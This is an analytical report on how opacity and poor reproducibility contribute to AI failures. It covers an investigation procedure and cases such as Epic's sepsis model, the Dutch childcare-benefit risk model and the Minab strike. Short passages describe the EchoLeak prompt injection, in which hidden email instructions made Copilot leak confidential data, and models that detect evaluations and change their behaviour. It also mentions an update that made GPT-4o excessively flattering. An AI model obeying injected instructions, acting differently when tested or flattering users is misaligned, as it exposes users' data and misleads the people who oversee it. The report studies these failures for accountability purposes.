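# Opacity and poor reproducibility as causes of AI failures: how to trace them, measure their growth and reduce them

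## What opacity and reproducibility mean for AI systems

Opacity in artificial intelligence is the lack of information needed to understand how developers built a system, how it behaves or why it gave a particular output. Reproducibility is the ability of independent investigators to reach the same conclusions by following the documentation the original team shared. Poor records can cause both opacity and poor reproducibility. If a team kept no record of its data, outsiders can neither properly understand the resulting system nor rebuild it. But a reproducible system can still be opaque. A laboratory can publish everything needed to retrain a large neural network, and others can do so successfully, without anyone knowing why the network turned down a particular loan application.

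Opacity and reproducibility both matter for AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, real-world harm. People need information to notice, trace and correct an error, and those affected by it need information if they want to dispute it.

### How developers train and test a model

In machine learning, a training algorithm uses examples supplied by the developer to work out how to turn inputs into outputs, whereas in ordinary software a programmer writes the rules. Most current AI uses neural networks, which pass data through layers of small connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. Training usually begins with random weights. The network produces an output, the algorithm measures the mistake and adjusts the weights to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over a very large number of examples. In an image model, the first layers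 may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that these features come out of the training process and that no human codes them. An engineer therefore has no line of code to look up when the model mistakes a lamp for a face.

Before training, developers choose settings, often called hyperparameters, such as how many layers the network has, how large each adjustment to the weights should be and how many times to go through the data. Training also uses random numbers. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) lists where they enter, including the order of the examples, the starting weights and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not fit its examples too closely. An algorithm generates the random numbers from a starting number,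 called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A different seed gives a different model. Bertrand and colleagues cite an experiment in which David Picard trained the same model many times, changing only the seed, and the accuracy scores differed by nearly 2% in the worst case.

Developers estimate how well a model will perform by testing it on data held back from training, called the test set. The score is a fair guide to later performance only if the test set resembles the cases the model will meet and the evaluation is free of data leakage. Leakage occurs when information unavailable in real use enters training or evaluation and inflates the score. Scores can mislead even without leakage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" for general-purpose systems, whose pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky they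 will be in real use.

A team's artefacts are the code, data, settings, weights and logs that it keeps or releases. Most of what follows depends on which artefacts exist and who can see them.

### Three forms of opacity

The most ordinary form is missing documentation. Nobody recorded where the data came from or which version of the model went into service, or the record never reached the people who needed it. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, checked conference papers for seven items and explain how each gap hinders an outside team. Without code or pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm in near-plain language), the team has to guess at what the algorithm did. Without the data, or a statement of how the researchers divided it for training and testing, the team must spend time and computing power looking for data that give comparable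 results. Missing details of hardware and software matter because a change of environment can shift results enough to alter a conclusion, especially where the margin was small. Without the experimental setup, the team has to search for the right settings again. Coakley and colleagues drew up the list for research papers, but a bank or hospital trying to rebuild its own model would run into the same gaps.

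There is some direct evidence that better documentation helps. In *From Guidelines to Practice*, Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026) watched people try to run published social-science methods in 47 sessions. Participants had the original documentation, improved documentation, or improved documentation plus a ready-made software environment. The improved documentation substantially reduced errors arising from the code repositories, and participants with the ready-made environment succeeded most often and finished fastest. With better documentation, the remaining failures came less from technical breakdowns and more from misunderstandings of the method. The repositories differed between the groups, however, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of the documentation and environment from those of the repositories.

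Training that cannot be repeated is a separate problem, and a team can have it even with fairly good notes. The usual causes are an unsaved random seed and non-determinism, which is variation in output between runs whose inputs and settings appear identical. For instance, different hardware can round the same arithmetic differently. Bertrand and colleagues describe a researcher who trains a network several times. Most runs score between 91% and 94% on the test set, but one scores 74%. The cause might be an unlucky ordering of the data, poor starting weights or dropout. If the researcher can repeat the bad run, they can change one of these at a time to see which restores the score. Otherwise, the low score stays unexplained, and nobody knows whether it will happen again.

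Finally, people may be unable to follow a model's decision logic, even when its records are complete and its training can be repeated exactly. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even someone competent to understand a model in principle may fail in practice, because it has too many connections and weights to examine as a whole. More documentation does little to help. A model card, the short document stating a model's intended uses, test results and limits, can show that the model makes more errors on one group of people than another without explaining why.

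### Burrell's division

Much of the literature divides opacity differently, using three types that Jenna Burrell proposed in 2016. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a work on AI in medicine, calls them intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. In the first, the owner keeps the model secret; in the second, the person looking at it lacks the skill to read it; in the third, the scale and complexity of its mathematics do not fit what Burrell calls "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

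The division is useful because the remedies differ. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) recommends education and independent expert advisers where people lack skill, and simpler models where the problem is complexity, though these may be less accurate. Secrecy is hard to remove because companies and governments have an interest in keeping it.

COMPAS, a proprietary statistical model, is a clear case of secrecy. American courts have used it in sentencing to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method but allowed the tool with written warnings, and forbade judges to let the score determine a sentence. Rost (2026) observes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the barrier is trade-secret law, and that any reviewer with statistical training could assess COMPAS if given access.

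Burrell's types explain why a given person cannot understand a system, while the three forms above describe what is missing, so the two schemes match only partly. Decision logic that people cannot follow is mostly Burrell's complexity, with some lack of skill mixed in. Secrecy accounts for some missing documentation, which a court can order a company to hand over, but other records were never kept and cannot be obtained this way. Unrepeatable training has no obvious place in Burrell's scheme. These mismatches matter to someone investigating a failure, because the next step depends on whether a company is withholding information or does not have it.

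The two answers can also be hard to tell apart from outside. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats opacity as a problem of incentives. An organisation that makes decisions about people may find it convenient that nobody can follow its algorithm, since this helps it avoid accountability, so the article advises against taking claims of technical inscrutability at face value.

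Rost argues that disclosure stops working as a remedy for the most capable systems. Some recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and in Rost's view full access to weights and training logs does not solve that. Rost offers the broader claim, that opacity changes in kind as systems become more capable than their overseers, as a hypothesis based on six cases rated by one person. The observation that models can detect evaluation has better support, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that models more commonly distinguish tests from real use than they did a year earlier. When models do this, even a complete and honest record of test results may describe behaviour that users never see.

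### Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability

Researchers use "reproducibility" and "replicability" inconsistently, sometimes with opposite meanings. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reports three patterns of usage that a review by Barba identified. Some fields treat the words as synonyms. Others use "reproducibility" for regenerating a result from the original data and code, and "replicability" for collecting new data and finding the same result. A third group reverses these definitions.

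The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a learned society for computing, awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. In 2020 it swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match usage outside computing, as ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records. A "Results Replicated" badge from April 2020 therefore means that another team obtained the result with the authors' artefacts, while the same badge from June 2020 means that the other team developed its artefacts independently, which is a much harder test.

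Machine-learning researchers also use "reproducible" to mean different things. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) sorted 101 papers that described themselves as about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability into eight topics. The largest topic, with 19.8% of the papers, was how to decide which of several competing models is best. Reproducibility in the sense of another team rerunning the original code on the original data accounted for 16.8%.

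From here on, the words have the meanings in this table.

| Term | Who does the work | What they work from | What has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same team | The same code, data and environment | The output |
| Reproducibility | Independent investigators | The documentation the original team shared | The conclusions |
| Replicability | Any team | Newly collected data on the same question | The findings, within their uncertainty |

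The definition of reproducibility comes from Gundersen (2020), *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, and the definition of replicability comes from the National Academies. The definitions partly overlap because Gundersen does not separate the two concepts. A team that has only a written description and must gather its own data is doing both.

Gundersen's definition is looser than ACM's about what has to match. It allows three degrees of success. In the strictest, a new run produces the same outcome, for example by assigning the same label to every image in the test set. In the second, the outcome differs, but the same analysis leads to the same interpretation. In the loosest, both the outcome and the analysis differ, but the conclusion is the same. This definition suits the study of failures reasonably well, because the claim at issue is usually something like "the model is safe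 to use on children", which can be checked without reproducing identical numbers.

Gundersen also describes a trade-off between ease of reproduction and generality. The more a team shares (text, then code or data, then everything), the easier it is for others to reproduce the result. But reproducing it from a description alone is stronger evidence that the finding is general, because the result did not depend on one piece of code or one dataset. A scientist may value that generality, but an investigator generally wants to know what went wrong with one particular model and needs the original artefacts to find out.

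Commercial language models do not fit any of these definitions well. A second team can send the same prompts with the same code, but the company may have changed the model in the meantime. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) concludes that repeating such studies fits neither ACM's "reproducibility" nor its "replicability". The second team cannot keep the model unchanged, and unless the company keeps the old version, perhaps nobody can test the original model again.

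### Four routes from opacity to harm

Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applications. An analyst retrains the model on a file of past loans from a shared drive and does not record where the file came from. The file's salaried borrowers are ordinary customers, but its self-employed borrowers come from the collections department, which deals with people who have fallen behind on payments. Nearly all the self-employed borrowers in the file have therefore missed payments, so the retrained model gives self-employed applicants lower scores.

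The error has entered unseen. A single line naming the source might have prompted a colleague to object before the model went into service.

The error then goes undetected. The analyst took the test set from the same file, so marking down self-employed applicants looks like accurate prediction and the model scores very well. The staff who monitor approvals do not know that the model changed in March, so when approvals for the self-employed fall, they blame the economy.

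In November a branch manager complains, but the engineers cannot diagnose the fault because somebody has overwritten the file and nobody saved the seed or the settings. They train a new model as best they can, and it approves somewhat more self-employed applicants than the old one did. They cannot tell whether the data, a setting or chance caused the difference, so they loosen the approval threshold for everyone without fixing the fault.

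A self-employed plumber whom the lender refused in June cannot contest the decision, because the letter gives a score but no reason. The plumber cannot show that self-employment counted against the application, and the lender's staff could not confirm this either. Defendants scored by COMPAS were in a similar position. According to Rost, they could not inspect the algorithm or contest its inputs, and had only the ordinary route of appeal.

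The skewed file, not opacity, made the model wrong, and a perfect record of the file would have left the skew in place. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, uses a classification with a category for lack of transparency or interpretability. The category's definition lists mistrust, difficulty in holding people accountable, and the inability to identify and correct errors, all of which accompany or follow an error rather than cause it.

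Opacity is therefore usually a contributing cause. Without it, the failure would have been prevented, caught sooner, corrected sooner or less harmful, even if opacity did not produce the error itself. Sometimes it does produce the error, or nearly does, as when an engineer loads last year's data because nobody labelled the files. More often the error has a separate source. Rost cites research finding COMPAS only marginally better than untrained volunteers at predicting reoffending. Publishing its formula would not have improved its predictions, though it would have given defendants information they could use to challenge them.

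The definition also limits when missing information can be blamed for a failure. If the lender's reviewers approved every retraining without reading the paperwork, a note about the source of the file would have changed nothing in March, so its absence did not contribute at that step. Its absence may still have contributed in November, when the engineers went looking for the note. Investigators therefore have to ask, for each stage of a failure, what people would have done with the information they lacked.

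## Finding out whether opacity contributed to a failure

Before judging what people would have done with missing information, an investigator has to know what happened, in what order, and which mistake led directly to the harm. Starting from the missing information is unreliable because nearly every AI system has gaps in its records, whether or not they contributed to a failure.

### The procedure

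1. Fix the event and the harm. State who suffered what, between which dates, and which version of which system was running. "The lender's model was biased" is too vague to investigate. "From March to November the lender refused self-employed applicants whom it would have accepted in February" is a claim that an investigator can check against the files.

2. Rebuild the timeline. Put in order every change to the model, its data, its settings and the staff procedures around it, along with the complaints, warnings and attempted repairs. Note when each person learned of each thing, because one office often has information that the next office lacks.

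3. Identify the direct error, the mistake that made the output or the decision wrong. It may lie in the data, in the code, in a rule that managers chose, or in someone's decision to act on a doubtful output. For the lender, it was the skewed file of past loans.

4. List what information was missing, and to whom. For each item, record who needed it, whether anybody had it at the time and, if so, why it did not reach the person who needed it.

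5. For each item, ask whether having it would have prevented the failure, revealed it sooner, shortened it or helped somebody remedy the harm.

The investigator grades each answer in the fifth step as established, likely or undecidable. An answer is established if documents, tests or later events show it directly. For example, if somebody at the lender found a backup of the overwritten file in December and the engineers spotted the collections-department borrowers the same afternoon, that would establish that losing the file had prolonged the failure. An answer is likely if the person had the authority and a reason to act on the information, and nothing suggests that they would have ignored it. It is undecidable if the records needed to settle it do not exist or the investigator cannot get them. A "no" also needs a grade, since an investigator can sometimes establish that the information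 would have made no difference.

The best evidence is usually what people did once they got the information. The earlier lack of it probably contributed to the failure if they withdrew the system within a week, and probably did not if they carried on as before. Testimony is weaker evidence, because a manager who approved a bad model has an obvious interest in saying they would have stopped it had they known.

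The same test applies to other possible causes. Bad data, weak oversight or an unlawful policy can each contribute to a failure alongside opacity, so finding one of them does not rule opacity out. The investigator should ask how much of the harm would remain if the other cause had been corrected but the information was still missing, and how much would remain if the information had been available but the other cause was still present.

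### Inferring causes from public reports

Outsiders often get stuck at the third step because they have only press coverage. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) offers a way to make informed guesses about the direct error. Its Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy labels entries in the AI Incident Database. Goals are what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition. Methods are how its developers built it, for example with a particular kind of neural network. Failures are technical causes, such as "concept drift", in which the world changes after training and the patterns the model learned no longer hold.

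The annotator first labels the system's goal, which press reports nearly always reveal, then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal and gathers what specialists know about such systems. From all this the annotator infers the likely methods, searches the earlier incidents again for those that share these methods, and then infers the likely technical causes. Each label comes with the passages that support it, the annotator's reasoning and a mark of confidence. "Known" means the annotator is nearly certain that the label applies, and "potential" means the annotator has above-average confidence that it does.

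Pittaras and McGregor tried the taxonomy on 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. Of the labels, 51% were "potential" rather than "known", and the "potential" share was probably higher among failure causes. Incidents had an average of 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 failure causes, so if nearly all the goals were "known", only about two in five of the method and cause labels can have been. The average of almost four causes per incident also suggests that the cause labels are better read as possible causes than as established ones.

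Accounts of how far the work got seem to conflict. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) states that no incident in the database has speculative labels from experts. This is hard to reconcile with the 41 incidents, or with *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), which lists the taxonomy as one of two that the database was already using.

In an investigation of opacity, the taxonomy helps only to identify the direct error, because the causes it lists are technical and it has no step for asking who knew what. It also relies on precedent. If annotators have blamed biased data for most earlier chatbot failures, they will tend to consider it first for the next one and may miss an unfamiliar fault.

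### What an investigator of AI agents needs

An AI agent carries out tasks by using software tools to take actions such as browsing, sending email or running code. One request can set off dozens of actions, which makes the timeline harder to rebuild. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to an individual's slip.

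Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from the developer and stay the same from one use to the next: the training data, the training method, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as an ambiguous request or a web page containing hostile instructions. Cognitive errors are visible failures in the agent's behaviour, such as overlooking an input, misunderstanding it, choosing badly or carrying out a sound plan incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use the term "cognitive errors" to classify behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

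A single failure often fits several categories, each of which points to a different repair. If malicious instructions on a web page cause an agent to send a user's data to a stranger, the page is a contextual factor, the lack of a filter is a system factor, and the agent's failure to tell the page's instructions from the user's is a cognitive error.

The framework's most practical part is its list of the records needed to test such explanations.

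| Records | Examples | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, pages and emails the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions, timestamps | What the agent received and did, in order |
| System documents and access | Change logs, training records, exact version, seeds and settings, access to the model itself | Whether a recent change introduced the fault, and whether the incident will recur in a rerun |
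| Tool information | Tool versions, permissions, instructions, error messages, the tool's state before and after | Whether a tool failed, was open to attack or gave the agent more power than it needed |

Ezell and colleagues distinguish what an incident report should include from what a developer should keep and hand over on request. Logs can contain private conversations, so a report might include a redacted version while the developer keeps the full one. The agent's written reasoning needs careful interpretation because it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

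How long a company keeps its logs limits what an investigator can find out. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt for no retention. If a harm comes to light three months later, investigators may therefore be unable to establish its cause, even if everyone cooperates. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping logs for longer where an agent handles, for example, people's money, and extending the period whenever an investigation begins. Adopting their framework was voluntary when they wrote, apart from emerging legal duties to report serious incidents.

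### When only outsiders lack the information

The most common mistake is to blame opacity for a failure because the analyst cannot find out what happened. EchoLeak, which Ezell and colleagues use as their worked example, shows how easy this mistake is to make. It was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Researchers reported the weakness and Microsoft fixed it.

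Ezell and colleagues concluded from public advisories that Copilot's scaffolding had failed to filter the malicious input and had let confidential data out. They could not determine how the filters worked, or whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. To find out, they would need the logs, the model's reasoning and the change records. Without these, it is hard to judge whether the repair was adequate. But Microsoft's engineers may have had all these records when they built the product, so the researchers' lack of access is not evidence that opacity contributed to the weakness. The public evidence is insufficient to determine whether it did.

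OpenAI's update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 made the model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which wrote that several changes "had looked beneficial individually" and may have caused the problem in combination. The people deciding on the release lacked information about how the model would behave, and would probably have held the update back if they had known. Weak testing is a rival explanation, but it overlaps with opacity because better tests would have given OpenAI that information.

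Outsiders' ignorance of why a system failed is not enough to show that opacity contributed, because outsiders lack a full explanation for almost every incident on record. Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025 and accept the criticism that media reports generally lack the technical detail to explain a failure. They mention one well-documented exception, the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Public investigators published detailed reports on it, which a researcher, Macrae, used with other accounts to identify 24 sources of risk. The investigation added to what the public knew about the crash but did not change its causes. Dixon and Frase want an independent agency to investigate major AI incidents, as transport safety boards investigate crashes.

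Outsiders' ignorance does count when they could have acted at the time. Such outsiders include a hospital choosing software and a regulator deciding whether to intervene. The first two cases depend largely on what people in these positions knew.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when treated early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released a proprietary model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

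*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations.

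The event is that hospitals relied for years on a tool that performed much worse than its supplier had reported. The harm is harder to establish, because the study measured missed cases and unnecessary alerts but did not show how many patients received worse treatment as a result.

The direct error was in how Epic defined and tested for sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's researchers, explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order enters the patient's record and can raise the score. The higher score then counts as a successful prediction even though the doctor already suspected sepsis, which is a form of data leakage.

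Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters, using 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, no better than guessing, when they also excluded scores from after the first sign of treatment. Part of the last drop could come from having less data early in a hospital stay, which Kamran and colleagues examined separately.

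Although the model was proprietary, publishing its formula would probably not have prevented the failure. In TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, an Epic spokesperson disputed that customers were uninformed. The spokesperson said that administrators could see the full formula and inputs on their own systems, and that Epic's customer website carried accuracy figures and information on the training. If so, the formula was hidden from patients and independent researchers but not from the hospitals that chose the tool. And a hospital could not have learned from the formula alone how well the model ranked its own patients before treatment.

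The missing test result is a better candidate. The Michigan study came three years after the model's release, and an earlier independent test would very likely have revealed the weakness sooner. But we can't tell whether publishing such a test would have kept the model out of use, because many organisations kept using it even after the Michigan study. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) says Epic reported in August 2025, four years after that study, that more than 100 organisations were still using the original model. Some may have found that it worked tolerably for them, since its AUC in the 2026 study ranged from 0.65 at one health system to 0.84 at another.

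Strong evidence supports weak oversight as a rival cause. Wong, Currey and colleagues observe that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. A hospital that had the scores and outcomes on its own computers could, in principle, have run the missing test itself.

Epic's other objections are weaker defences of the model. The spokesperson said that the Michigan study had skipped the tuning required before real use and had picked a threshold that produced more false alarms. A different threshold would change the 67% and 18% figures but not the AUC, which covers all thresholds. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the dispute was over the definition of sepsis. The definition was therefore the most useful thing Epic could have put prominently beside its accuracy figures.

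Epic released a second version in 2022, with a standard international definition of sepsis, a different type of algorithm and tuning on each hospital's data. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic said development began in February 2021, four months before the 2021 study appeared. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, better than the old model at every site. These results fit the explanation of the original error, but Epic made several changes at once, so the comparison can't show which helped most.

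The new version still produces so many false alarms that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis arising in the next 12 hours. At Michigan, the researchers also had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria within the first hour, before they had the blood count that the model needs for a reliable early score. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would miss both problems.

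### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

In the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, the authorities wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments, sometimes of thousands of euros. Much of the scandal did not involve an algorithm, so the first step is to identify the part that did. The Dutch finance ministry told parliament in a letter that the benefits office had used a risk model from April 2013 to November 2019 (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Each month the model gave new or changed applications for rent and childcare benefit a score from 0 to 1, and staff checked as many of the highest-scoring ones as they had time for. The office withheld a new payment or a requested increase during the check, sometimes for months. If a parent did not send documents, or the office failed to file them properly, staff could wrongly cut the benefit.

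The staff who carried out these checks did not know the score or the reason for the selection. *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, describes parents who asked what mistake they had made and got no answer, partly because the officials did not know either.

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for violations that included the use of this indicator.

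Opacity did not cause the office to adopt the indicator. Staff chose it in 2013, after a fraud involving Bulgarian nationals and because, in their experience, applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. The deputy ombudsman questioned it that same year and, after the office explained it, concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. The direct error was therefore an unlawful policy, and the people responsible knew about the indicator.

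They did not know, or did not try to find out, what the model was doing overall. The ministry admitted that the office had evaluated how the model worked technically and how much money it brought in, but had given too little thought to its purpose and its overall output. The model's selections were not properly examined until the end of 2019, for an official advisory committee. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare applications, people without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000 were over-represented. A regular count of who was being selected would likely have revealed the pattern years earlier. The ministry says the office stopped using the model because it needed the staff to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints, and does not give these figures as the reason.

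Missing paperwork contributed more clearly to the model's formal shutdown. Management permanently shut the model down in July 2020 because it did not comply with European data protection law. The office had not adequately described the privacy risks and safeguards in the required assessment, which management adopted only in March 2021. It cannot be known whether an earlier assessment would have led the office to remove the nationality indicator, since the office had already defended the indicator to the ombudsman.

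The regulator also lacked information it needed. In July 2017 the tax administration told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select childcare applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office withdrew those statements as incorrect or incomplete. The office had already dropped the nationality indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer predicted errors well. An accurate answer in 2017 would likely have ended the unlawful processing sooner, perhaps by more than a year. The published findings do not establish whether the official who wrote the answer was concealing the indicator or did not know about it.

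It is harder to say what would have changed if the reviewers had known why the model selected each file. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) treats their ignorance as a central failing of an unaccountable "black box". But a reviewer who sees a score of 0.9 may start looking for fraud, whereas one who sees only the application has to judge it against the law. So we cannot tell whether showing the scores would have prevented wrongful decisions. Telling parents why the model had selected them would likely have helped them to challenge the selection, but it would not have protected them from the benefit rules, under which a small mistake could lead to a very large repayment. The ministry itself blames the harshness of those rules for many of the large debts.

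Amnesty International and the ministry agree that the model learned from files it had selected, but they still disagree about the effect. Amnesty describes a discriminatory loop in which the model flagged non-Dutch nationals more often. The ministry says that the weight of nationality fell over the years as reviewers found more correct applications from non-Dutch people. The ministry released more than 70 documents but could not promise that the set was complete, because staff had never put most of the working papers in a central archive.

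### Anthropic's three serving faults

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic described the three faults responsible. All were in serving, meaning the computers and software that run a finished model for its users, rather than in training. The harm, poor answers and wasted work, was milder than in the other events, but the case is useful because the people who lacked information were the developer's own engineers.

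The first fault sent some requests to servers Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected under 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made the fault far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of those requests. The second fault was a configuration error that occasionally made the model produce out-of-place text, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The third was a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. The bug sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word.

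These mistakes were ordinary engineering errors that better records would not have prevented. But opacity may help explain why they lasted so long. The symptoms overlapped and varied between types of hardware, so the complaints looked like random, inconsistent deterioration. Anthropic's routine quality tests did not pick up what users were noticing, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company had no clear way to connect them with the traffic change made that day. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on unrelated operations and on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

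It is reasonable to treat the delay as established, although the evidence is the company's own account, because a developer has little to gain by admitting that it failed to connect a surge of complaints with a change it had just made. Weak testing was an equally important cause. It is hard to separate from the missing information, because more sensitive tests on the live service would have supplied much of that information. The change logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend would have helped only if somebody had compared their dates with those of the complaints.

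The privacy rules kept useful evidence from the engineers, but they also protected users. An investigator can find that a lack of information prolonged a failure without concluding that the organisation should have collected or opened everything.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and it reportedly ran Claude at the time.

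Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

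Only the first step of the procedure can be completed with public information. The harm is clear, but no public timeline shows who proposed the target, what the system displayed, which warnings arrived and who approved the attack. Outdated intelligence is the leading explanation for the direct error. Even if that is correct, the old information could have reached the decision-makers through Maven, through Claude or through people using neither.

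The reported causes also differ in whether they suggest opacity. If officers ignored warnings, they had the information and failed to use it, which is a failure of oversight. Over-reliance on AI might involve opacity, if staff could not see where a recommendation came from, or staff might have been able to check and not done so. Amodei's statement shows that the head of the company supplying the model lacked information after the strike, but not what information the people approving it lacked beforehand.

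The public evidence therefore cannot establish whether opacity contributed, or whether an AI model contributed at all. The records that could settle this are the system's logs for that target, the version in use, the date shown on the screen for the intelligence, and the names and times of the approvals. Opacity about the date contributed if the screen showed no date and an officer would have checked the intelligence on seeing that it was old, but not if the date was shown and nobody checked.

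## Counting incidents and testing whether opacity-related ones are growing

To tell whether opacity is contributing to more AI failures over time, somebody has to examine many incidents from different years and count those in which it played a part. Several public trackers list AI incidents, and their totals are rising, but none of them records whether missing information contributed.

### How the trackers collect and label incidents

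Anyone can submit a news story or other public report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether it qualifies. An incident need only be an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). The Minab strike therefore has an entry, number 1492, although no public evidence yet establishes that an AI model contributed to it. The editors merge reports of the same event into one entry, however large the event. The whole Dutch childcare-benefit scandal therefore counts the same as each of two Florida scams in which fraudsters used AI-generated pictures of missing dogs to demand vet's fees from the owners.

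The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that relies on software instead. It collects news in many languages and groups articles about the same event. An AI-generated note then explains whether the event is an incident, which caused harm, or a hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. The monitor finds far more events than the AI Incident Database, whose editors work more slowly and see mostly English-language coverage of prominent cases.

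AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a repository that also takes submissions from the public. Its definition covers public events that cause or could cause harm, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). For *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), researchers at the University of Waterloo compared AIAAIC with the other two collections and found that it included most of the incidents in them. Adding the three totals together would therefore count many events more than once.

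The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. It uses a language model to label 1,600 entries by type of risk, cause and severity of harm, based on the reports behind each entry. The Initiative reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the article on this. Elsewhere it says it has not completed a systematic validation study, and it advises readers to treat trends in the labels as indicative.

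### What the totals show

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The yearly number stayed below 100 until 2022. These figures can still change because editors keep adding incidents from past years.

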